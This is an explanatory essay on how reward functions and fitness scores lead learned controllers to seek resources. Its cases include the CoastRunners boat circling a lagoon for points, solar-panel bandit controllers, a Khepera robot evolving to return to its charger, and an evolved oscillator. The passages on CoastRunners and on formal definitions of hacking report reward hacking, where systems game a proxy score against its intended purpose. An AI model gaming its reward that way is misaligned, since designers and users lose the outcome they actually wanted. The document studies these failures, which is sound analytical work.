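# How reward functions lead physical control systems to seek resources and reshape their surroundings

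## What a reward function tells a machine to do

Reinforcement learning is a method of building controllers by trial and error. Engineers write a reward function, a rule that gives the controller a number at each step, and a training program adjusts the controller to increase the total of these numbers. The engineers do not specify how each motor, valve or heater should behave. Researchers have used this method to steer high-altitude balloons, control the magnets of a fusion reactor, and teach robots to walk.

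The reward function is the only statement of the task that training uses. A physical machine needs energy, equipment, space and computing power, and its actions can change how much of each it has. If drawing more power or moving an obstacle increases the total reward, training favours doing so, whether or not anyone intended it.

### A robot that collects cans

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives a small example in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A mobile robot with a rechargeable battery collects empty drink cans in an office. Separate components handle its navigation and its arm. The learning controller repeatedly makes one high-level choice, and it observes only whether the battery charge is high or low. The robot can search for cans or stand still and wait for someone to bring one. When the charge is low, it can also return to its base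 and recharge.

The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can it collects. If the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. A search that starts on high charge leaves the charge high with probability α and otherwise reduces it to low. A search that starts on low charge leaves it low with probability β and otherwise drains the battery completely. At each step, the robot observes its charge, chooses an action, receives a reward, and finds the battery in its next state.

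A problem of this form is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions (the action space), the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and the reward at each step. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. Real machines rarely meet this condition, because a controller receives sensor readings rather than the state itself. Engineers often compensate by giving the controller some memory of earlier readings.

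By convention, the chapter treats anything the controller cannot change at will as part of its environment, including the robot's own motors, sensors and battery. Battery charge is therefore part of the environment, like a can or a door, and the robot's actions can raise or lower it.

The rule by which the controller chooses an action from what it observes is its policy, usually written π (pi). Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time:

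$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $G_t$ is the return counted from step $t$, and $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. At γ = 0.9, a can that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about 35 percent as much. At γ = 0.2, rewards beyond the next two or three steps count for almost nothing.

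The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, turns this sum over the whole future into a relation between one step and the next:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\bigr]$$

$V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, the highest expected return that any policy can get from there. The term $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ gives reward $r$ and next state $s'$. The bracket adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, the sum averages this over the possible outcomes, and the maximum selects the action with the highest average.

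The textbook leaves the robot's parameters as letters. In this example, α and β are both one half, a search brings in two cans on average, waiting brings in half a can, and γ is 0.9. On low charge, driving home to recharge is then worth about 12.4, waiting about 11.7 and searching about 11.3. The best policy is to recharge, although the trip itself earns nothing, because all of its worth comes from the second half of the bracket, the value of having a full battery afterwards. If γ falls to 0.2 and nothing else changes, waiting is worth about 0.6 and recharging about 0.5, so the best policy on low charge is to wait in the corridor for someone to bring a can.

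The equation describes the best possible policy, but training often fails to reach it. A trained policy may also pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization.

### Why designers write proxies

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to base rewards on what they want done, not on how they think it should be done. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

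This is good advice, but it is hard to follow. Nobody has a sensor for "the office is tidy", so the robot's designers count cans instead. A measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want is called a proxy. Designers also use proxies when success is too rare to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising machine learning results, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that a learning program wins so rarely that it cannot learn from a reward for winning alone. Researchers use the game's running score instead. In other tasks, people can recognise success but cannot write down what it is, so they train a second model on human judgments to supply the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that these judgments may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context.

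Designers also add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that these extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they take a mathematical form called potential-based.

The standard example of a proxy reward going wrong comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a controller the company trained to play the video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress along the course, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the racing. The controller instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it steered the boat in circles there, timing its turns to hit them as they came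 back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average about 20 percent higher than human players.

Such behaviour is called reward hacking, which means gaining high reward in a way that defeats the reward's intended purpose. Dharna and colleagues note that the same reward would probably not have sent the boat in circles if the track had lacked a lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere. Because the fault also depends on the surroundings, reading the reward function is not enough to find it.

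In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal test. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy π. A proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_1) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_2) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi_1) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi_2).$$

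Their example is a household robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean, where the owner cares equally about all three. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives cleaning the attic alone a score of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms a score of 0, while the owner would score these at 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never scores one clean room higher than two.

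Very few proxies pass this test if the controller may use any policy, including those that choose at random between actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy then passes only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so rates every policy the same. Even so, many hackable rewards produce useful machines. A proxy fails the test if any change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, even if training would never find that change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same objection, that knowing a proxy is hackable isn't enough to tell whether the trained policy will do good or harm.

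The timing of the failure should worry a designer more. Skalse and colleagues describe training runs in which the proxy and the true reward climb together for a while, until the true reward suddenly collapses and the proxy keeps climbing. Krakovna and colleagues note that a stronger training algorithm can also find an intricate solution that a weaker one would have missed. Good behavior with a weaker learner is therefore weak evidence that a reward function will work with a stronger one.

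### Where the surprises come from

Reward hacking accounts for only some of the behavior that surprises designers. Suppose the can-collecting robot learns to tip cans out of its bin and pick them up again, because every pick-up earns a reward. The reward measures the wrong thing, as it did with the boat. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues, who divide such errors further into misweighting (the right quantities in the wrong proportions), ontological errors (the wrong quantity standing for the right idea) and scope errors (the right quantity, measured over too small an area or too short a time).

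Now suppose the robot collects cans as intended but drives over network cables to reach them. Counting cans was a fair measure of the job, but the designers left out a penalty for broken cables or a rule that kept the robot away from them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hypothetical drone with this kind of problem, which earns reward for hovering near the people it serves and drains its battery dangerously while doing so. In a real case, the fusion controller held its plasma stable with coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. Designers sometimes foresee such side effects. For a robot arm that earns a reward of 1 for each object it moves, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* suggests a small negative reward for jerky motion.

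Or the robot might park outside the lunch room at one o'clock and collect more cans than on any search route its designers had considered. In that case the reward would be correct, and the controller would have found a better way to earn it than the designers knew. A famous example comes from the board game Go. In 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a kind of move on the fifth line of the board that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Commentators suspected that the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, which was its only objective.

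These surprises call for different responses. If the reward measures the wrong thing, designers can rewrite it. If it lacks a penalty, they can add one or remove the offending action from the action space. If the machine has found a better method, they should leave it alone and perhaps copy it. These categories can be hard to separate, though. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into flawed rewards and under-constrained environments, but call the boundary between the two fuzzy. Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's move on the same spectrum as outright gaming and say that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. The classification depends on what the designers intended, which they often haven't written down before the surprise occurs.

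### Using a resource and seeking one

A robot searching for cans uses battery charge, which is ordinary use of something the task requires. When the battery is low, the robot drives to the charger. The trip earns no reward, and the policy includes it only because a full battery lets the robot collect cans later. This is resource-seeking, which means gaining or keeping the use of energy, equipment, space or computing power because it raises later reward. Resource-seeking is instrumental, meaning that it serves as a means and earns no reward in itself. It can also be what the owners want, as it is here.

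Environment reshaping means changing the surroundings so that more reward becomes available. If the robot nudges a door open to pick up one can, it is doing its job, but if it wedges the door open so that it can reach a second room for the rest of the day, it has reshaped its environment. A scratch it leaves on the door is a side effect, which is a change that the reward function neither rewards nor penalizes. The wedged door may also be a side effect, because the reward function might not include any term for doors.

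The Bellman equation suggests a way to distinguish using resources from seeking them, which is to test whether an action still earns reward when its effect on what the controller can do later is removed. Searching does, because it brings in cans now, but recharging does not. This comparison requires a second training run with the link to later reward cut, or at least a close reading of the reward function. Watching a robot roll onto its charger is not enough.

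### Evolution as another kind of search

Some of the clearest physical cases come from evolutionary search. A program generates a population of candidate designs, tests each one, and scores it with a fitness function. It keeps the high scorers and makes altered copies of them, repeating the process over many generations. In its usual form, evolutionary search has no reward at each step and no value function, only a score for the whole trial, and it can change a circuit or a body as well as a policy. But selection, like reinforcement learning, depends on a number and not on how a design achieved it. A design that secures energy early in a trial can still benefit if the trial is long enough for the energy to raise the final score. Dharna and colleagues report that an evolutionary search over gaits for a six-legged robot found a way to move upside down, and that a reinforcement-learning method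 for a simulated humanoid found a way to slide on its hips, both with almost no use of the feet.

### What kind of evidence there is

Reports of such behaviour rest on hardware trials, simulations, or researchers' memories. Hardware trials include physical effects that nobody thought to model, such as stray signals and mechanical strain, but they are slow and can break things, which tends to keep the number of runs small. Simulation allows thousands of runs and exact counts, but the behaviour may depend on an error in the simulated physics. Krakovna and colleagues reply that a simulator bug is only one kind of false assumption, and that real infrastructure has bugs of its own. This is a fair account of the mechanism, but it does not show that any particular trick would carry over to a physical machine. Researchers can recall details that a log file does not record, especially what the designers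 had expected, but memory can distort numbers and embellish good stories.

*AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026 as the sequel to a collection about evolutionary search, relies heavily on recollection. It presents 26 curated accounts of work by more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, and the other ten come from the public record. Dharna and colleagues gathered accounts by circulating a call for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially where the behaviour might look unsafe, and by approaching researchers who had told them such stories before, for example over drinks at conferences. They mostly left out staged tests for manipulative or coercive behaviour.

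Recording these stories from the people who were there is valuable, since most had circulated only by word of mouth. But the collection cannot show how often such behaviour occurs. Nobody sent in the uneventful training runs, so there is no total to compare the 26 accounts with. The abstract's claim that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI" may well be true, but cases chosen because they were surprising cannot establish it.

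Only two of the accounts involve physical hardware, an evolved circuit and the fusion controller, and both come from material that was already public. Retelling also introduces small errors. For example, Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners as an Atari game from a standard research suite, but OpenAI, which ran the experiment, says it was part of Universe, the company's own training software.

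## Solar panels that learn where to point

A solar panel on a motorised mount can follow the sun across the sky. The usual controller, called a tracker, computes the sun's position from the date, time and location, then turns the panel to face the sun as directly as possible. Kelly and Gibson (2009), in *Improved photovoltaic energy output for cloudy conditions with a solar tracking system*, put the gain from two-axis tracking at 30 to 50 percent over fixed-tilt panels.

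The panel's owner wants electricity, and a small angle is a proxy for it, though a very good one in sunny weather. In *Bandit-Based Solar Panel Control* (2018), Abel, Williams and colleagues tried doing without this proxy. Their group at Brown University rewarded controllers for the energy the panel collects, intending them to find the right angles by trial and error. Most of their evidence comes from simulation, and the rest is a few hours of measurements from a rooftop prototype.

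### Three kinds of light

Light reaches a panel by three routes. Direct light comes straight from the sun, diffuse light comes from the rest of the sky after air and cloud have scattered it, and reflected light comes off the ground and nearby surfaces. Abel and colleagues add them up as follows:

$$R_t = R_d\,\theta_d + R_f\,\theta_f + R_r\,\theta_r$$

$R$ stands for irradiance, the power of light per square metre, not for reward. $R_t$ is the total on the panel, $R_d$ is direct light, $R_f$ is diffuse light and $R_r$ is reflected light. Each θ (theta) is a factor between 0 and 1 set by the panel's angle. A tracker makes $\theta_d$ as large as it can without accounting for the other two factors. But a panel that turns towards a low sun also turns away from part of the sky, so $\theta_f$ falls as $\theta_d$ rises.

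In a hypothetical example, the sun is 30° above the horizon and the ground reflects a fifth of the light that falls on it. A panel facing the sun is tilted 60° from flat. The factor for direct light is the cosine of the angle between the sun and the direction the panel faces, which is 1 for this panel and 0.5 for a flat one. The simplest model of diffuse light, according to Sandia National Laboratories, a United States government research centre, treats the whole sky as equally bright. In this model, a panel tilted by an angle $T$ receives a fraction $(1+\cos T)/2$ of the diffuse light that a flat panel would, or 0.75 at 60°. Ground fills the remaining quarter of the tilted panel's view.

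Suppose on a cloudy day the direct light is 50 watts per square metre, measured facing the sun, and the diffuse light is 200, measured on a horizontal surface. On a clear day, the direct light is 800 and the diffuse light is 100.

| Sky | Panel | Direct | Diffuse | Reflected | Total (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | Flat | 25 | 200 | 0 | 225 |
| Cloudy | Facing the sun | 50 | 150 | 11 | 211 |
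| Clear | Flat | 400 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Clear | Facing the sun | 800 | 75 | 25 | 900 |

Under cloud, the tracker's panel collects less than one lying flat, and a tilt of about 23° would collect more than either, at 234. Under the clear sky, the panel collects the most when it faces the sun exactly, because with these numbers the diffuse light it loses by tilting equals the reflected light it gains.

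A panel that follows the sun under cloud wastes about 23 watts per square metre compared with the best tilt, while one that lies flat under a clear sky wastes 400. Pointing at the sun therefore fails as a proxy mainly when there is little energy to lose, which helps explain why conventional trackers work so well. This also limits how much a cleverer controller can gain over a year. More precise tracking won't recover the loss under cloud. Abel and colleagues cite one algorithm that locates the sun to within 0.0027°, but a panel a full degree off loses only about 0.015 percent of its direct light.

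An engineer can also remedy this with a hand-written rule. Kelly and Gibson measured the light during cloudy periods and found that, under a fully overcast sky, a level sensor received more light than a tilted one. They proposed that panels follow the sun when it is visible and lie flat when cloud covers the sky. A learned controller is justified only if it does better in conditions this rule misses, such as partial cloud, bright ground or the shadow of a nearby tree.

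### The simulated panels

Abel and colleagues tested two kinds of learning algorithm. They describe the main one, LinUCB, as a method for "contextual bandits", problems in which a controller observes its situation, picks an action and receives a payoff, and in which the action has no bearing on later situations. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.) LinUCB chooses the action with the highest score:

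$$\text{action} = \arg\max_a \left(\hat{w}_a \cdot x + \sigma_a\right)$$

Here $x$ is the list of observed quantities, such as the sun's position and the panel's angle, and $\hat{w}_a$ is a list of learned weights for action $a$. Their product is the energy the algorithm predicts from that action. $\sigma_a$ measures how uncertain the prediction is. It starts large and shrinks as the controller tries the action more often, so LinUCB tests rarely used angles before settling on the ones that yield the most energy.

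The other algorithm, SARSA, is a standard reinforcement-learning method that does take the future into account. It keeps an estimate $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\hat{Q}(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[r + \gamma\,\hat{Q}(s',a')\bigr]$$

The bracketed term has the same form as the one in the Bellman equation, and η (eta) sets how far the estimate moves. The method is named after the letters $s, a, r, s', a'$.

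The simulated panel tilted on one axis, and the controllers acted every five minutes of simulated time. SARSA could tilt the panel 5° forward, tilt it 5° back or leave it where it was, while LinUCB had one action for each possible angle. The group ran the simulation for Juneau in Alaska, New Orleans, Sydney and Tokyo, with ground as reflective as concrete, and repeated each run ten times. For comparison, they simulated a conventional tracker and a panel that never moved. The controllers observed the angles of the sun and panel in one set of runs, and a synthetic 16-by-16-pixel picture of the sky in another.

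With the angles as observations, LinUCB collected the most energy at three of the four sites. In Tokyo the tracker won, although LinUCB improved enough during the run to pass the fixed panel and SARSA. For New Orleans, the group broke down the average energy by type of light:

| Controller | Direct | Diffuse | Reflected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 1,382 | 102 | 175 | 1,659 |
| SARSA | 1,182 | 115 | 73 | 1,370 |
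| Tracker | 975 | 112 | 105 | 1,192 |

Overall, LinUCB was 39 percent ahead of the tracker and SARSA was 15 percent ahead. In a smaller trial for Alaska and Japan, the group gave the panel a second axis, and the tracker outperformed the learners. It collected 30 to 100 percent more than a fixed panel, and the group described LinUCB as "not too much worse". The second axis multiplies the number of positions that LinUCB has to try. If each axis covers 180°, steps of 5° give 37 positions on one axis and 1,369 on two. The group reduced the number by enlarging the steps to 20°, so even the best choice could leave the panel 10° off on each axis.

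Earlier simulations by Abel, Reif and colleagues also gave mixed results. In *Toward Improving Solar Panel Efficiency using Reinforcement Learning* (2017), every learner that observed the sun's true position beat the tracker in Mildura, Australia. In Reykjavik, LinUCB collected less energy than a fixed panel.

### A lead too large for its explanation

Abel and colleagues argue that LinUCB beat the tracker in New Orleans because the tracker minimises an angle, while the learner maximises energy directly and so makes better use of the available light. This is right as a general account of proxies, but it does not fit their figures. Direct light supplies 407 of the 467 units by which LinUCB leads. The tracker should have collected more direct light than LinUCB, because it minimises the panel's angle to the sun, and a panel collects the most direct light when that angle is smallest. If LinUCB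 had gained its lead by giving up some direct light for more diffuse and reflected light, it would have collected less direct light than the tracker.

The simulation also left little room for the effect in the worked example. The group write that changes in weather, though significant in reality, had no effect on the energy collected in the 2018 simulation, so it could not include the cloudy afternoon on which a flat panel beats a tracker. *Improving Solar Panel Efficiency Using Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Reif and Littman, 2017) gives the simulator's equations, which fix diffuse light at between 5.5 and 13.5 percent of direct light, depending on the time of year. The group's introduction gives a typical range of 15 to 55 percent. With the sun at 30° and concrete underneath, light in these proportions would let a panel gain only about half a percent by turning away from the sun to the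 best angle.

Something else must have produced most of the lead. One likely cause is that the group set up the tracker badly for a single-axis panel. They report that the tracker sometimes collected less than the fixed panel in those runs, even though it could have held the same angle.

The other possible explanation is an error in the simulator. The formula for $\theta_d$, as printed in 2017, can give values above 1, although the factor is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. For a flat panel with the sun due south and 45° up, the correct value is 0.71, but the printed formula gives 1.41. It also gives that flat panel more direct light than one facing the sun. This may be only a misprint that isn't in the program. But if the program uses the same formula, a learner would be rewarded for finding the angles where the error is largest, while the tracker would keep pointing at the sun. Exploiting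 the error in this way would be a mild case of reward hacking, even though the experiment was meant to show the benefit of removing a proxy.

In a simulation, a formula calculates the energy a panel produces, so the result is only as accurate as the formula. The best argument for testing the idea on hardware is that a learner rewarded for measured output does not depend on a model of the sky.

### The panel on the roof

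The group built a single panel that turned on one axis through nearly 180°, with a small computer to run the controllers and a webcam to record the sky. They put it on the roof of a university building in Providence, Rhode Island, and ran it over a week. After each action, a controller waited one minute while the equipment measured the incoming energy. In three hours on 9 September 2017, LinUCB gathered 77,103 joules, the tracker 26,600 and SARSA 12,220.

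Abel and colleagues warn that the data behind the nearly threefold lead over the tracker are so limited that "no valid conclusions can be drawn". The controllers shared one panel in thirty-minute turns, so a cloud or the shadow of a tall building could spoil one controller's turn and be gone by the next. The group suspect that this happened to both SARSA and the tracker. When nothing shaded the panel, LinUCB performed about as well as the tracker, as expected from the physics of a clear sky. Repairs and upgrades also kept interrupting the learning, so each controller had only several hours of continuous practice.

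A much fairer test would have used two identical panels side by side, one for each controller. Without such a test, the paper's claim that learning can increase the energy a panel harvests rests on the simulation, which has the problems described above.

A reward based on measured output can still omit the energy a motor uses to turn the panel. LinUCB turns the panel often while trying new angles. Abel and colleagues (2017) criticise trackers for ignoring this energy use, but their own experiments set it to zero. The owner gets the energy gathered minus the energy spent gathering it, so a controller rewarded only for the energy gathered may move the panel too often.

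Other engineers have pursued the same aim without trial and error. Sandia National Laboratories' *Single Axis Tracking via Sky Imaging and Machine Learning* describes a model that estimates the best angle for a panel when a cloud hides the sun. According to Sandia Lab News, the laboratory trained a neural network on images of the sky to find the brightest region, so that an ordinary camera could replace an expensive light sensor. The brightest region is another proxy for energy, but under broken cloud it should be a closer proxy than the sun's computed position.

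### Energy as the reward, not the means

A controller that learns to gather as much energy as it can appears to be seeking resources. The test is whether it still behaves this way when later reward stops counting. The Brown group ran this test for a different reason, training one version of SARSA with γ set to 0, so that only immediate reward counted, and another that also valued future reward. The two performed almost identically. LinUCB, which has no term for future reward, did better than either at most sites.

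The Bellman equation shows why planning ahead brought no gain. The sun moves about 1.25° across the sky in five minutes, whatever the panel does, and the panel can turn 5° in that time. The panel can therefore soon reach a good angle from almost any angle it takes now. As a result, the discounted value of the next state adds nearly the same amount to every action's score and rarely changes which action scores highest. Planning ahead could help if the reward included a penalty for movement, because the controller would then have to weigh a small gain now against a turn it might have to reverse ten minutes later.

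So the panel gathers energy because energy is the reward, not because energy helps it earn reward later. The prototype came a little closer to using energy as a means to later reward, since a battery connected to the panel powered the control electronics. But the reward didn't include the battery's charge, and even if it had, LinUCB could not have learned to save charge for later.

The controllers also did not take over any equipment. They only tilted the panel, using the motor their designers had given them. Where they really did beat the tracker, they had found a better solution to the stated task, as the can-collecting robot would by waiting outside the lunch room. There appears to be no documented case of a learned controller moving solar panels in a way its designers had not provided for. The controller that carries its panels to a sunnier field is an invented example, useful for working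 out the effect of discounting.

A more realistic worry is that tilting one row of panels on a solar farm can put the next row in shadow. Abel and colleagues list shading by neighbouring panels among the things that trackers ignore, but they controlled only one panel. On a farm, a controller rewarded for its own row's output would have no reason to avoid shading the row behind. If it did shade that row, it would be taking light from its neighbours using only the tilting motor it was given. The designers could remove the incentive by rewarding the output of the whole farm.

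## An evolved robot that found its charger and an evolved circuit that picked up radio waves

The solar controllers gathered energy because energy was their reward. Floreano and Mondada (1996), in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, instead scored a small wheeled robot on speed and on keeping clear of walls, with no term for energy. After ten days of evolutionary search, the robot was driving back to a charger just before its battery ran out. A few years later, engineers at the University of Sussex used evolutionary search to look for a circuit that oscillates, and some of the resulting circuits amplified radio signals from the laboratory's computers. Both teams used physical hardware and published measurements, but the explanation of the circuit's behavior is less certain than the measurements.

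### A robot with a twenty-second battery

The robot was a Khepera, a research model 55 millimetres across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. It drove around a 40 by 45 centimetre arena. A tower of small lamps in one corner was the only light in the room. A black patch on the floor beneath the tower, extending out to about 8 centimetres, represented a charger.

The battery charge that the robot came to seek was simulated in software, although the friction, sensor noise and collisions were real. A full charge lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and driving onto the patch restored it instantly. Floreano and Mondada simulated the battery to save time. The robot's own battery ran for 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, so using it would have stretched the experiment to about six years. The robot drew its actual electricity through a cable, which also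 connected it to the workstation that ran its controller.

The controller was a small neural network, made of simple units that pass numbers to one another through weighted connections. Its twelve inputs were the eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, a sensor for the brightness of the floor, and the battery level. Five hidden units connected these inputs to the wheels. They also received their own previous activity, which gave the robot a short memory. In each generation, 100 networks controlled the same robot in turn. The weights stayed fixed while a network was in control, so all of the improvement came from selection over 240 generations.

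At each step the robot earned

$$\Phi = V(1-i)$$

where $V$ is the average speed of the two wheels and $i$ is the reading of whichever proximity sensor is most active, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Driving fast in open space therefore scores well. Steps on the black patch earned nothing. The program added up the rest and divided by 150, the largest number of steps it allowed any network:

$$F = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t\,(1-i_t)$$

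$T$ is the number of steps the network survived, which was 50 if it never recharged.

In an earlier corridor experiment, the same researchers had included a third factor that rewarded driving straight. They dropped it here, so even a robot spinning on the spot in the middle of the floor could score reasonably well. They hypothesised that a simpler score and richer surroundings would lead to more complex behaviour than the score specified, and the trips to the charger were what they had hoped to see.

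### Back with five steps to spare

As evolution went on, the best networks survived longer, and in the last 90 or so generations they also spent less time on the patch. To find out how, Floreano and Mondada tracked the robot with a laser positioning device while it ran the best network of the final generation, and recorded the activity of every unit.

The robot drove at nearly full speed, turned sharply at the walls, and returned to the charging patch when its charge had fallen to about 0.1. That was enough for roughly five more steps, or less than two seconds. It stayed on the patch only long enough to turn round and leave. In another test, the researchers started it from four places at equal distances from the patch. It avoided the patch when its battery was full but drove straight there when its charge was 0.12.

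The scoring rule probably explains this fine timing. The robot scores nothing while it is on the patch, so fewer visits are better. A robot that always returned at half charge would make five visits in a life of 150 steps, while one that returned with five steps left would make three. Returning any later would add little to the score and risk a dead battery.

The recordings suggest how the network did this. The activity of one hidden unit, v_h4, stayed low while the battery was well charged. Once the charge fell to a critical level, the activity climbed steadily until the robot arrived at the patch. When the researchers switched off the lamps, the robot made its usual runs and turns at first, but spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle of the arena, probably looking for the light. They concluded that homing starts when about 18 steps of charge remain, which is a little over a third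 of a full charge.

The same unit, v_h4, also carried information about the robot's location. The researchers held the network's feedback signals constant, set the robot down at many points in the arena, and took one reading at each. The unit's activity varied smoothly with position, in a pattern that depended on which way the robot faced. The researchers compared this to the "place cells" of a rat's hippocampus, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, but claimed only that the two functioned similarly. Battery level made almost no difference to these readings, so the unit's role as a battery monitor appeared only while the robot was driving.

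This evidence is correlational. When the researchers cut all the feedback connections, the robot could not navigate properly, but that does not show what any one unit contributed. Disabling only v_h4 would reveal more about what it does.

The behaviour was reliable within narrow limits. From some starting points the robot missed the patch on its first pass, usually by a few millimetres and never by more than 3 centimetres. A repeat of the experiment with different initial weights reached comparable performance in 150 generations. But when the researchers put small obstacles in the arena from the start, the robots never learned to recharge regularly. Adding the obstacles after the robots had found the charger helped only a little, and after almost 1,000 hours the best robots could reach it from very few starting positions. Floreano reports in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers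 in Changing Environments* that populations of recharging robots adapted very quickly to other important changes.

### Survival as a hidden term in the score

Floreano and Mondada write that their fitness function specifies neither where the charger is nor that the robot should reach it. That is true of the formula for $\Phi$, which even counts against charging when taken step by step, since the robot scores nothing on the patch. But the robot's total score also depends on $T$, and only charging can raise $T$ above 50. Since $\Phi$ can never exceed 1, a robot that never recharges cannot score above 50/150, or one third, however well it drives.

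Suppose two robots both earn 0.6 on every step away from the patch. One never charges, and the other makes three visits of three steps each and survives to the limit. The table shows their scores under the original rule and under a variant that divides by the number of steps the robot lived.

| Robot | Scoring steps | Total divided by 150 | Total divided by steps lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never charges | 50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
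| Charges three times | 141 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Under the actual rule, charging nearly triples the score. Under the alternative, charging slightly lowers the score, so selection would tend to remove it. The researchers did divide by the number of steps in their corridor experiment, but this made no difference because every robot lived for exactly 80 steps. Ending a life when the battery emptied and dividing by a fixed number together gave the robots a reason to seek energy, though neither choice appears in the formula for $\Phi$, where a reader would look for the robot's goal.

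The researchers acknowledge in their summary that variable life length favoured robots that discovered the charger. Elsewhere they describe the timely return to the charger as one of several "sub-goals created by the agent itself", which gives the robot too much credit. Selection produced the route, the timing and the way to combine battery level with location, but the researchers created the need to recharge and supplied a battery gauge, a floor sensor and a lamp over the charger.

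Charging is still a clear case of resource-seeking. If the robot could drive on with an empty battery, charging would no longer help it score later, and a trip to the patch would only lose it points. Survival is an implicit condition of reward here, because the robot must survive to earn more points even though the score doesn't count survival itself.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of selection in computers. One resembles animal breeding, with a fitness function that expresses what the researcher wants. The other resembles natural selection. It has no explicit fitness function, and digital organisms compete for whatever they need to copy themselves, such as processor time or storage space. This second kind selects mostly for gaining resources. The robot experiment falls between the two, and its designers proposed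 moving it closer to natural selection by dropping the fitness function and copying whichever robots lived longest. Robots would then have needed only to survive, so one could have parked on the black patch until its 150 steps ran out, which would have scored almost nothing under the original formula.

### An oscillator without capacitors

An oscillator is a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. In a conventional design, the timing depends on a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains away. Lower frequencies generally need larger capacitors, which are difficult to build into a chip, so manufacturers usually add them outside it at some expense. To avoid this, Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator that ran at a precise frequency without capacitors. He and Jon Bird describe the results in *The evolved radio and its implications*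 (2002). Dharna and colleagues, who retell the story in their collection, instead explain the missing capacitors as a way to force the search towards a non-obvious solution.

Layzell had built a board for such experiments, which he called the evolvable motherboard. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, reports that the board has about 1,500 electronic switches, all of which a computer can set in under a millisecond. The switches determine how the components plugged into the board connect to one another. In this experiment the components were ten transistors. Each candidate design was a list of switch settings, and the program tested it by setting the physical switches and measuring the circuit's output.

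The target was 25 kilohertz, or 25,000 cycles per second. After a pause of 5 milliseconds for the equipment to settle, the program took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds, so it judged each circuit on 2 milliseconds of output. The fitness function was

$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\text{ Hz} \\[1ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60\text{ Hz} \end{cases}$$

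Here $a$ is the average amplitude of the output, $f$ is its average frequency, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies among the 20 readings, and $k$ is a constant. The part in brackets is largest when the frequency is on target. The ratio in front of it is 1 for a perfectly steady frequency and smaller for one that varies. The cut-off at 60 hertz kept circuits from scoring with the 50-hertz hum of the British mains supply. Layzell had therefore foreseen that a circuit might pick up a signal from its surroundings.

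The term $a$ on its own rewards any output, including noise. Layzell added it because his preliminary trials, which rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of an oscillation, had failed. Ten transistors joined at random almost never oscillate, so nearly every circuit in those trials would have scored the same, leaving selection with almost no differences to act on. The extra term is a form of reward shaping. With it, 10 of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency and with amplitudes of at least 100 millivolts.

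### How the board became a receiver

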